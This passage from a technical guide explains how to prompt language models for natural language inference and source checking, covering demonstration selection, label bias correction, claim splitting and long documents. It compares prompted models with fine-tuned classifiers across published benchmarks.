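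They also measured how far the model's mix of labels was from the true mix, using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each label's predicted and true shares. MultiNLI's labels are balanced, so a model that always gave the same label would score 0.67. Llama 3.2 scored 0.26 without demonstrations and 0.28 with one entailment demonstration, but 0.61 with one neutral demonstration, which made it give one label almost all the time.

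Showing only one label is risky even with more demonstrations. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave eight demonstrations to six small models that had not been trained to follow instructions. One task was to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. When all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right. Qwen3-8B scored 42% when one of the eight was labeled "dog" and 0% when none was.

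Models trained to follow instructions also failed when they got the bare prompt, with accuracy 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced demonstrations. Putting the prompt in the usual chat format reduced the loss to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, but the benefit varied between model families. Liu did not test NLI, but including a demonstration of every label has no downside. It does not prevent every collapse, since Phi-4-mini collapsed even with one demonstration of each label.

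Models can also favour the labels that come last. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, and it then called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit advertising, reports that the rate of false alarms depended on which label came nearest to the new item, and that order mattered most when there were few demonstrations.

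In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering demonstrations with that of replacing them. They tested 15 models on topic classification, exam questions and mathematics, but not on NLI. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when they reordered the same demonstrations and 2.3 points when they replaced them. For GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more than choice. Trying 16 to 32 orders on labelled development items was enough to find one nearly as good as the best, but this took about 250 items to work reliably. A good order for one dataset was no better than average on another.

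With only 80 development pairs, searching for the best order is mostly a waste of effort, because at 85% accuracy the standard error is 4 points, twice the typical effect of order. It makes more sense to mix the labels, as in the prompt above, and run each new pair with two or three different orders. If the verdict changes with the order, a person should look at that pair.

### Explanations and reasoning before the answer

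A demonstration can also include an explanation of its label. For the lisinopril pair, the explanation could be "Doctors also prescribe lisinopril for heart failure, so the premise does not establish the diagnosis." The model then writes an explanation of the new pair before giving a label.

*Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on SNLI and seven sets of misleading or difficult pairs, including HANS and ANLI. Each prompt had eight demonstrations. The explanations came from people, from ChatGPT alone, or from ChatGPT given three explanations written by people. The table gives average accuracy across all the test sets, counting ANLI's three parts separately.

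| Model | No explanations | By people | By ChatGPT alone | By ChatGPT, after human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.6 | 50.5 | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 58.2 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 64.8 |
| Vicuna 30B | 58.5 | 57.6 | 57.1 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 59.8 | 57.6 | 47.0 | 63.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 70.4 |

Explanations that ChatGPT modelled on human ones helped all five models, by 4 to 8 points. Explanations written by people helped only two models, and those that ChatGPT wrote on its own made four worse. People's judgments of quality were a poor guide to which explanations would help, as three of the four researchers who rated explanations preferred ChatGPT's to the human ones.

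These models are far less capable than current ones, many of which reason before answering without being shown how. Explanations in the demonstrations are therefore probably less useful now for getting the model to reason, but they can still teach it a rule specific to the domain, such as that a prescription does not prove a diagnosis. Someone who wants explanations for many demonstrations could write three by hand, have a strong model write the rest, and correct those.

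He et al. changed two things at once, since the models both read explanations and wrote their own. A result from Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri suggests that clearer instructions can account for some gains that look like the effect of reasoning. What they call a "chain-of-thought" prompt described the steps of the task in detail, but they limited answers to five tokens, so the models had no room to write out their reasoning. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy rose from 60.5% with an ordinary few-shot prompt to 80.8% with this one. The other six models gained between 0.3 and 3.6 points.

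A fair test of reasoning should keep the instructions the same and change only whether the model writes its reasoning before the label. For source checking, having the model quote the sentence that supports its verdict helps, because a program can check that the quotation appears in the source and a reviewer can read it in seconds.

### Reading the answer

The simplest way to get the verdict is to have a program search the model's written answer for the label. Wang and colleagues found that fixed rules did this more accurately than asking the model to extract the label from its own response, as long as the response had the requested format. But a careless rule can reverse the verdict, since a program that searches for "entailment" will also find it in "not entailment". If the model reasons first, its reasoning may mention all three labels, so the final label should be on its own line. Answers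 without a valid label should be counted separately, because treating them as neutral would hide a fault in the prompt.

If the model's probabilities are available, a program can read those instead. At the point where the label should begin, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program scores each label by the logarithm of its probability. Suppose the scores are −0.4 for entailment, −1.5 for neutral and −2.3 for contradiction. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.10, with the remaining 0.01 belonging to other words. Entailment has the highest probability, so it is the verdict. Dikaios and colleagues used this method, rescaling the label probabilities to sum to one.

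The user can use the development pairs to set a threshold for the probabilities, such as accepting a claim only if entailment gets at least 0.9. But some commercial services don't provide probabilities. The probabilities are also less informative when the model reasons first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then. The user can instead run the prompt several times with some randomness and count the verdicts.

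When a label has more than one token, the program adds the log-probability of each token given the ones before it, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) point out in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* that this puts longer labels at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the label's probability by a number below one. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, but this can favour the longer label instead.

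Suppose that "entailment" is one token with a probability of 0.60, and "not" has a probability of 0.40. After "not", the word "entailment" has a probability of 0.95. The probability of "not entailment" is therefore 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, so "entailment" is the more likely label. But the geometric mean of the longer label's token probabilities is √0.38 = 0.62, which is higher than 0.60, so scoring by the mean selects "not entailment" instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense correct for this by also dividing by the score that each label gets on an empty input. Their method worked well on datasets with many long labels, but it lowered scores on two simpler datasets where the demonstrations already covered every label, as they should in NLI. Using one-token labels, such as "yes" and "no", is easier.

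### Correcting answer bias

A model may give one label too high a probability on every pair. This *answer bias* can come from the demonstrations or from the label words themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave higher probability to words common in its training text. *Beyond Performance* (2024) reports substantial label bias in ten models across 279 classification tasks. The bias remained in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt included demonstrations.

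In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found the same problem in 12 open models on SNLI and MultiNLI. The models answered with the digits 0, 1 and 2, and generally favoured 1, which stood for entailment. Llama 3.1 8B never gave the digit for contradiction. The few-shot prompt had only two demonstrations, so it left out at least one of the three labels, which may have contributed to the problem.

The usual correction subtracts each label's average score over many pairs:

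corrected score = log p(label | this pair) − average of log p(label) over many pairs

Here it is with the scores from above and some invented averages:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for this pair | −0.4 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Average score | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Corrected score | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 |

The verdict changes from entailment to neutral. This model gives entailment a high score on almost every pair, so −0.4 is typical, but −1.5 is far above its usual score for neutral.

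Estimating the averages is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in place of the new text and treated any preference among the labels as bias. This works poorly for entailment because a text entails itself. If the premise and the hypothesis are both "N/A", the model is right to prefer entailment, but the correction treats that preference as bias. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that correcting with "N/A" lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%.

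Zhou and colleagues instead average the scores over a batch of real, unlabelled items. This raised PaLM 2-S from 68.5% to 75.1% on MultiNLI and from 46.2% to 59.8% on the first part of ANLI. It worked even with only about ten items.

However, averaging over unlabelled pairs can be misleading if one label really is much more common. Take a model with no bias and two labels. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other one 0.1. If half the claims are supported, both labels have an average score of −1.20, so the correction changes nothing. Now suppose that 90% of the claims are supported:

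| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.33 | −2.08 |
| A new claim with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Corrected score | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The model gave the new claim a fairly high probability of being supported by the source, but the correction rejects the claim. With these averages, the correction rejects any claim whose probability of being supported is below about 0.85. The average for "supported" is high because most claims are supported, and the correction wrongly treats this as bias.

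Zhou and colleagues' correction does not always reduce accuracy on unbalanced data. On CB, where few items are neutral, it raised PaLM 2-S from 45.7% to 78.2%, presumably because the model's bias was severe. But nobody can tell from unlabelled pairs alone how much of a label's high average score is due to bias.

Bhatt and Ivanova solve this by averaging over labelled pairs with equal numbers of each label. In the example, both averages would again be −1.20. With 100 such pairs, the correction raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 5.4 points on SNLI and 9.9 on MultiNLI. For the version trained to follow instructions, the gains were 3.7 and 4.7 points.

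A correction should not be reused after the prompt changes. Bhatt and Ivanova counted the transfer of a correction as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Only 10% of transfers between prompts or between models met this standard, and 22% of transfers between datasets did. Someone with 80 development pairs should first compare how often the model and the annotators gave each label, to see whether there is a bias to correct. If the shares are close, leaving the scores uncorrected is safer.

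### Claims with several parts

A summary sentence often makes more than one claim. For example, the metformin record supports the first half of "The patient stopped metformin because of nausea and switched to gliclazide", but it does not mention gliclazide, another diabetes drug. A model judging the whole sentence may overlook the unsupported half. Even if it correctly answers "neutral", that answer doesn't show which half is unsupported.

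The solution is to split the sentence into statements that make sense on their own:

1. Rewrite it as separate statements, replacing every pronoun with a name: "The patient stopped metformin because of nausea" and "The patient switched to gliclazide".
2. Check that together they mean the same as the original, with no detail lost or added.
3. Judge each one separately against the same premise.
4. Combine the verdicts. The sentence is entailed only if all the parts are. If any part is contradicted, so is the sentence. Otherwise it is neutral.

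Splitting too finely causes a different error. Suppose that another patient's record has these two sentences:

> Stopped metformin in May because of falling kidney function. Had nausea in June after a meal out.

If a program splits "The patient stopped metformin because of nausea" into "The patient stopped metformin" and "The patient had nausea", this record supports both parts even though the original claim is false, because neither part includes the causal link. Splitting statements with "if", "or", "only" or "before" carries the same risk. It is best to split only where each part could be true or false independently of the others, and to keep causes, conditions and comparisons whole.

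Errors on individual parts also add up over a sentence. If the checker correctly accepts 95% of supported parts and its errors are independent, it accepts all parts of a fully supported five-part sentence only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The user should measure accuracy on whole sentences as well as on parts.

### Long documents

A patient's file may have hundreds of sentences, but only two or three matter for a given claim. There are three common ways to use such a file as the premise, and each can fail differently. In these invented examples, the relevant sentences are far apart.

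| Premise | Sentences in the file | Claim | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | "Started metformin in March." / "Metformin stopped after two weeks." | The patient is taking metformin. | The model overlooks the second sentence and answers "entailment". |
| Sentences found by a search | "Started metformin in March." / "Could not tolerate the new tablets, so stopped them." | The patient is taking metformin. | The search misses the second sentence, which does not name the drug. The model answers "entailment". |
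| One sentence at a time | "Started metformin on 1 March." / "Stopped metformin on 15 March." | The patient took metformin for two weeks. | Neither sentence is enough alone, so the model answers "neutral" both times. |

If the file fits, using all of it is the simplest option and the only one that leaves nothing out. If it doesn't fit, the program should report an error instead of cutting off the end. Long inputs also cost more, especially if the demonstrations contain whole documents. Short demonstrations are cheaper, but they don't show the model how to find evidence in a long text.

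A search reduces the premise to a few sentences that a person can also check. Adding the sentences before and after each result helps show what phrases such as "the new tablets" refer to, but only if the drug's name is nearby. The search should also cover evidence against the claim, for example by adding "stopped", "allergy" and "declined" to the search terms. A better prompt can't make up for evidence that the search missed, but the user can count how often the search finds the supporting and contradicting sentences if annotators marked them when they labelled the test pairs.

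Judging one sentence at a time makes it easy to see which sentence led to the verdict. The usual rule is to accept the claim if any sentence entails it, which gives the model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the model wrongly finds entailment in one of every 200 irrelevant sentences, and these errors are independent. In a file of 200 irrelevant sentences, the chance of at least one false entailment is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. The rule also needs a way to handle conflicts, since an early note may support a claim that a later one contradicts. In medical records, dates can settle many of these conflicts, but only if the program stores each sentence's date.

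If a file fits in the prompt, it is reasonable to start with the whole text and have the model quote its evidence. If the file is too long, splitting it into overlapping passages of about a page keeps most related sentences together and takes far fewer runs than splitting it into single sentences. A claim that depends on two distant pages can still be wrongly judged unsupported, so when no passage supports a claim, the model should judge it again with the most relevant passages combined.

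## Comparing the accuracy of prompted models and trained classifiers

A prompted language model is usually a much larger network than a trained classifier, with far more pretraining, and it learns the task from a few demonstrations instead of many thousands of labelled pairs. Most comparisons change both the network and how it learns the task, so they can't show which difference matters. Stacey and colleagues varied them separately, which makes their 2025 experiment the most useful one for someone choosing between a prompted model and a trained classifier.

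### The same outside tests for three kinds of checker

They compared a large DeBERTa trained on all of SNLI, about 550,000 pairs, with two commercial language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tested each language model with a prompt containing three demonstrations with written-out reasoning, and again after fine-tuning it on 10,000 SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with results on the outside test sets averaged within two groups.

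| Checker | SNLI | Six harder sets | Five easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on all of SNLI | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

DeBERTa beats the prompted models by 8 and 11 points on SNLI, but they beat it by 16 and 28 points on the harder outside sets. On the easier outside sets, GPT-4o-mini leads DeBERTa by 3.5 points and Gemini is about level with it.

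Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and DeBERTa both learned the task from SNLI, so the gap between them shows roughly how much the larger network contributes. On the harder sets, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini leads DeBERTa by 11.2 points. The prompted model leads DeBERTa by 16.3 points, so most of its lead comes from the network and its pretraining, and prompting instead of fine-tuning adds only 5.1 points. On the easier sets, the network adds almost nothing and prompting adds 3.4 points.

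This split is approximate, because DeBERTa had 55 times as many training pairs. But more SNLI pairs would probably not have helped GPT-4o-mini on other datasets. When the researchers increased its training set from 5,000 to 20,000 pairs, accuracy rose slightly on SNLI, stayed the same on the harder sets and fell from 81.0% to 79.2% on the easier ones.

The prompted models also reasoned before answering. SNLI's training pairs have labels but no reasoning, so the fine-tuned models presumably answered directly. Some of the benefit credited to prompting may therefore come from reasoning.

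### Results on individual datasets

The averages hide several exceptions. The first six sets in this table are the harder ones.

| Test set | DeBERTa | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Gemini, prompted | Gemini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, part 1 | 53.2 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 79.7 | 72.7 |
| ANLI, part 2 | 41.5 | 63.9 | 58.1 | 71.5 | 64.1 |
| ANLI, part 3 | 37.1 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
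| COPA-NLI | 51.4 | 63.6 | 56.2 | 92.3 | 75.8 |
| INLI, implied entailments | 45.8 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 85.1 | 58.8 |
| WANLI | 61.6 | 64.9 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 87.8 | 84.6 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.2 | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| FEVER-NLI | 68.4 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| SciTail | 74.9 | 84.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| INLI, other pairs | 78.5 | 87.3 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 85.1 |

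DeBERTa still beats both prompted models on MultiNLI by 3 to 6 points, probably because it has already learned from SNLI how workers given much the same instructions as MultiNLI's label pairs. A prompted model can't learn as much about those habits from three demonstrations. DeBERTa also beats prompted Gemini on SciTail by two points.

In COPA-NLI, a model is given an event and must choose which of two others is more likely to be its cause or effect. Stacey and colleagues made the dataset from an older one and included every question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, so guessing scores 50%. DeBERTa scores barely above that, while prompted Gemini scores 92.3%.

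The INLI row for implied entailments is harder to interpret because every pair in that set, including the one about the shopper who forgot to bring a bag, is an entailment. A checker that always answered "entailment" would score 100%. Fine-tuning lowers Gemini's score from 85.1% to 58.8%, but Gemini may have become stricter about what counts as entailment without getting worse at understanding the text.

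Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on SNLI lowered its accuracy on SciTail by 12 points, and the drop grew with the number of SNLI pairs. When fine-tuned on MultiNLI instead, the model scored 85.6% on SciTail, one point above the prompted version. It also roughly matched the prompted version on FEVER-NLI and WANLI, but did much worse on COPA-NLI (50.1%) and the implied entailments (47.1%). The effect of fine-tuning on accuracy on a new dataset therefore depends heavily on the training data.

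### Whether the test sets favour one side

The researchers called a dataset hard if fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. The fine-tuned model's average on the hard sets is therefore necessarily low, which exaggerates how much accuracy it lost through fine-tuning. Averaging over all 11 sets avoids this problem. GPT-4o-mini then scores 73.1% prompted and 68.7% fine-tuned, Gemini scores 77.9% and 72.9%, and DeBERTa scores 62.6%. Fine-tuning on SNLI still lowers both language models' accuracy by four or five points, so the main finding doesn't depend on how the sets were divided.

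Half of the hard sets come from ANLI, where DeBERTa was bound to do badly because people wrote the pairs to fool encoder classifiers like it. Without ANLI, prompted GPT-4o-mini's lead on the hard sets shrinks from 16 points to 10.

Contamination could favour the language models. Most of these datasets had been public for years, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen some of them in training. INLI, however, appeared in 2025, after the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini used in the experiment. Prompted GPT-4o-mini leads DeBERTa there by 15 points on the implied entailments and by 9 on the other pairs. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may well explain part of it on the older sets.

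### Choosing better pairs for fine-tuning

Stacey and colleagues also tried to keep the gains from fine-tuning on SNLI without losing accuracy elsewhere. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service don't let customers alter the training procedure, which rules out most debiasing methods. The researchers instead changed the training data, replacing at most 500 pairs for each label and keeping the total at 10,000. The table gives the change in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

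| Replacement pairs | Harder sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI pairs that the fine-tuned model got wrong | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| SNLI pairs that it was least sure about | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| SNLI pairs that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Three SNLI hypotheses joined into one | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Machine-written pairs with one-sentence premises | −0.8 | +3.7 |
| Machine-written pairs that combine facts from four sentences | +1.3 | +2.6 |

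To find the pairs that the model was least sure about, they used the *entropy* of its probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If the three labels get probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10; if they get 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.11. Training on high-entropy pairs gave the largest gain on the harder sets. The gain wasn't statistically significant with five training runs, but with 20 runs it was significant, though smaller, at 0.9 points.

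Many of the pairs that the model gets wrong have wrong labels, so they may not be a better choice than the high-entropy pairs. One of the researchers read 50 of these pairs and disagreed with 54% of the labels, compared with 24% for the high-entropy pairs and 4% for ordinary SNLI pairs.

Machine-written pairs had unreliable labels too, so the researchers labelled each one eight times with GPT-4o-mini and kept it only if all eight labels agreed. Filtering the pairs that combine several facts in this way raised scores on the harder sets by 2.3 points.

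On the harder sets, none of these methods made a fine-tuned model as accurate as the same model with a prompt. The best fine-tuned result was 61.1% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 64.8% when prompted, and 68.7% for Gemini, compared with 76.9%. On the easier sets, machine-written pairs made fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini as accurate as the prompted version and put fine-tuned Gemini four points ahead. Fine-tuning is therefore reasonable for text that resembles the easier sets, but a prompt is the better choice for harder text when there are no labelled pairs from the domain.

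### Statements checked against documents

Most of the pairs above are short. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a task closer to source checking, deciding whether a document supports a statement. It uses 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks covering news summaries, chatbot answers, meetings, scientific claims and financial tables. It compares 12 language models, prompted with no demonstrations and with nine, to MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter fact verifier fine-tuned for this task. The table gives macro-F1 for some of the models after the researchers corrected labels and removed ambiguous examples.

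| Model | No demonstrations | Nine demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B (fine-tuned) | 81.2 | – |

Demonstrations helped every language model but one, and most of the larger models beat MiniCheck when given them. The choice of demonstrations hardly mattered for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine.

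Demonstrations may help partly by making the models stricter. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o accepted 83% of the statements whose wording or context was unclear. With them, it accepted 57% of those with unclear wording and 67% of those with unclear context. The demonstrations may not account for the whole difference, because the prompt without them used instructions from a different project.

The exception seems to be Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was among the best models without demonstrations, at 86.0. It was already the strictest model on ambiguous examples, and nine demonstrations made it stricter. Its score on SciFact's original labels fell from 88.6 to 80.0. A model can evidently become too strict, and a user can detect this by counting how many supported claims it rejects in the development pairs.

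MiniCheck's weakness was complex reasoning. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, it scored 60.0, while o1 with demonstrations scored 78.5. On Hover, where the evidence is spread over several Wikipedia articles, MiniCheck scored 76.8 and o1 scored 87.9. On the 11 benchmarks that contain mainly summaries and chatbot answers, MiniCheck scored 86.7, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B with demonstrations.

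All the language models in this experiment date from 2024 or early 2025. Current ones are far more capable, so these scores probably understate what a prompted model can do now.

### Labels corrected with the help of language models

About 16% of the 1,749 examples turned out to be mislabelled or ambiguous. To find them, Seo and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Four language models judged every example. If at least one disagreed with the benchmark's label, the example stayed under suspicion.
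2. GPT-4o-mini then assessed the disagreeing model's explanation for completeness, logic and faithfulness to the document. Only explanations that passed all three checks went further.
3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 remaining examples together with the explanation. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 errors by the models.

People rechecked a label only if a language model disagreed with it, which saved a lot of work because each example took about four minutes to read. But if all four models agreed with a wrong label, it stayed in the test and the models were still marked correct. Every correction therefore moved a label towards some language model's answer. The annotators also read that model's argument before deciding, which may have swayed them.

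The researchers left the four models out of their ranking for this reason, but other language models probably make similar judgements. After the cleaning, o1's score without demonstrations rose by 12.7 points and MiniCheck's by 7.8, which moved MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine models.

The scores on the ambiguous examples show the same effect. Without demonstrations, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 on them against the original labels, while random guessing would score about 50. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks follow different conventions for unclear cases. A simpler explanation is that these examples were put in the group because a language model's answers had contradicted their labels, and o1's answers did too.

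The cleaning exaggerated the language models' lead but didn't create it. On the original labels, which this selection can't affect, o1 with demonstrations still beat MiniCheck by 3 points on the 11 benchmarks of summaries and answers, 10 on Hover and 16 on CoverBench. Demonstrations also still helped, raising GPT-4o's score from 76.8 to 83.3 on the 11 benchmarks.

The researchers warn that the 16% also does not apply to the 14 benchmarks as a whole, because they had already used a language model to discard unverifiable statements and had balanced the labels.

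### A classifier that could hardly answer "not enough evidence"

Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) reported a much larger gap in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*. Their 2,035 claims come from SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts, and CliniFact, which does the same for clinical research. For each claim, a search picked the five most relevant sentences from the source. A ready-made DeBERTa model, trained on MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI, classified the claim against each sentence separately. Three small language models received all five sentences together, with instructions but no demonstrations.

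| Checker | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | "Not enough evidence" claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.4% | 0.32 | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 0.64 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 0.72 | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 0.79 | 96% |

The classifier did worse than a program that always answers "not enough evidence", which would be right 50.4% of the time. The main cause is the rule that turned its five sets of probabilities into one verdict. The program weighted each sentence's probabilities by its relevance and added them up, which gave a total E for entailment and a total C for contradiction. It then computed

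support = E / (E + C)

and answered "support" if this was at least 0.52, "contradict" if it was 0.48 or less, and "not enough evidence" only in the narrow band between them. The neutral probabilities play no part in the formula.

For one claim in CliniFact, the classifier assigned 97% of the weighted probability to neutral, which was in effect the correct answer. The remaining 3% was split about 55 to 45 in favour of entailment, so the program's rule discarded the neutral result and the program answered "support". The same thing happened with many other claims. The program got 978 of the 1,025 "not enough evidence" claims wrong, and in 61.5% of these cases more than 90% of the probability was neutral.

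Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left out the neutral probabilities so that four irrelevant sentences would not outweigh one good one. This addressed a real problem, but they chose the rule and its threshold on 166 SciFact claims, none of which was labelled "not enough evidence". Every "not enough evidence" answer therefore counted as an error, so the tuning favoured a rule that almost never gave that answer. They also tried a rule that took the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities among the five sentences and answered "not enough evidence" if neither reached a threshold. That rule could have used the neutral verdicts, but it scored lower on the 166 claims.

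By a rough calculation, the classifier's accuracy would have risen from 37% to 67% if the program had answered "not enough evidence" for the roughly 600 misjudged claims that were more than 90% neutral, without losing accuracy on the other claims. The language models would still have been ahead, but by 10 to 14 points instead of about 40.

The comparison is harder to interpret because all the "contradict" claims come from SciFact and all the "not enough evidence" claims come from CliniFact. On SciFact alone, the classifier scored 74.3%, within the language models' range of 70% to 78%. But the rule helped the classifier there, because "not enough evidence" was never the right answer.

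Among the language models, Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for a third of the supported claims. Llama 3.1 found only 39% of the contradictions, and Mistral only 27%. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 have almost the same accuracy despite making different errors, so anyone choosing among such models would need to test them on each label.

### Requiring both checkers to agree

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues found that combining DeBERTa with a language model lowered macro-F1, from 0.79 to 0.74 with Qwen3, from 0.72 to 0.67 with Llama 3.1 and from 0.64 to 0.60 with Mistral. Their program answered "support" or "contradict" only when the two models agreed, and "not enough evidence" otherwise. They had expected the combination to help, since two checkers that make different errors might do better together.

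The rule lets DeBERTa, the weaker checker, veto a language model's verdict. When the two disagreed, the language model was right about 77% of the time. With Qwen3 as the language model, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones.

A cautious user might accept more missed claims in return for fewer false approvals, but the reduction in false approvals was often small for the number of claims missed. With Qwen3, the share of supported claims that the program accepted fell from 63% to 49%, while the share of "support" verdicts that were correct stayed at 94%. With Mistral, the share of "support" verdicts that were correct rose from 75% to 82%.

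When DeBERTa and Qwen3 gave the same verdict, it was right 91% of the time. A team could accept those verdicts and have a person read the rest, but the two models agreed on only 31% of the claims, so the person would still have to read most of them. The models would probably have agreed much more often with a better rule for combining the classifier's five judgements, and the experiment would be worth repeating with such a rule.

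### Scientific sentences, where trained encoders win

The clearest evidence against prompting comes from MSciNLI, Sadat and Caragea's dataset of sentence pairs from computer science. Its task is also called scientific NLI but uses different labels. A model decides whether the second sentence contrasts with the first, draws a conclusion from it, restates or specifies it, or is unrelated to it. Lappin reports an F1 of 77.2 for the encoder RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the dataset's training pairs, and 51.8 for Llama-2, the better of two prompted language models.

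Models newer than Llama-2 also scored lower than trained classifiers. Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025), in *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, built a test set with the same labels from psychology, engineering and public health. They fine-tuned encoders on about 229,000 pairs from computer science and gave language models four demonstrations, one for each label. SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers, had a macro-F1 of 78.2 on the new subjects. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.0 with demonstrations and 55.6 without them, and GPT-4o scored 62.7 and 50.3. Increasing the number of demonstrations from four to twelve raised the score of Phi-3, a smaller model, only from 57.2 to 58.3.

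How the researchers made the labels helps to explain the result. A program found sentences that began with a linking phrase, used the phrase to label each sentence's relation to the one before it, then deleted the phrase. "However" marked a contrast, and "Therefore" marked a conclusion. An encoder can learn to predict the deleted phrase from 229,000 examples, but four examples and a short description convey little of that skill to a prompted model.

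Human annotators checked the 3,253 test pairs, and Shaik and colleagues kept only the 2,791 on which the annotators' label matched the program's. The test set covered subjects that were new to the encoders, but its labels came from the same method as those in their training data.

The encoders could also do much better than guessing, which would score about 25, without seeing the first sentence. SciBERT scored 56.5 from the second sentence alone, almost as high as Phi-3 with both sentences and four demonstrations. Some of the encoders' lead therefore probably comes from recognising the style of sentences that follow "However" or "Therefore". Shaik and colleagues conclude instead that their dataset has no artefacts of this kind, because scores dropped so much when the first sentence was removed.

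For source checking, the result is mainly a warning about unusual labels. A source might support both a restatement and a conclusion, but this task treats them as different answers. If a domain has its own labelling convention and a team has thousands of examples of it, the team should expect a trained classifier to be more accurate than a prompted model. With only thirty examples, the team can't train a classifier, so the comparison doesn't apply.

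### Earlier tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Older comparisons also show that classifiers are more accurate on datasets like the ones they trained on. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) compared a version of GPT-3.5 with encoders fine-tuned on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI's matched genres, GPT-3.5 with three demonstrations scored about 72%, and the best encoder, a very large DeBERTa, scored 92%.

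They then added an irrelevant sentence to the test items, and GPT-3.5 fell to 41% and DeBERTa to 72%. When they instead changed a number, both models scored below 50%. When they replaced a word with its opposite, GPT-3.5 scored 82% on MultiNLI and DeBERTa scored 79%. On SNLI, the same change reduced GPT-3.5 to 45%, while a small BERT trained on SNLI scored 95%. GPT-3.5's results also varied a lot with the wording of the prompt.

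Chen and colleagues published these figures in March 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The kinds of alteration are still worth copying. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to thirty premises takes a few minutes and doesn't change the correct labels.

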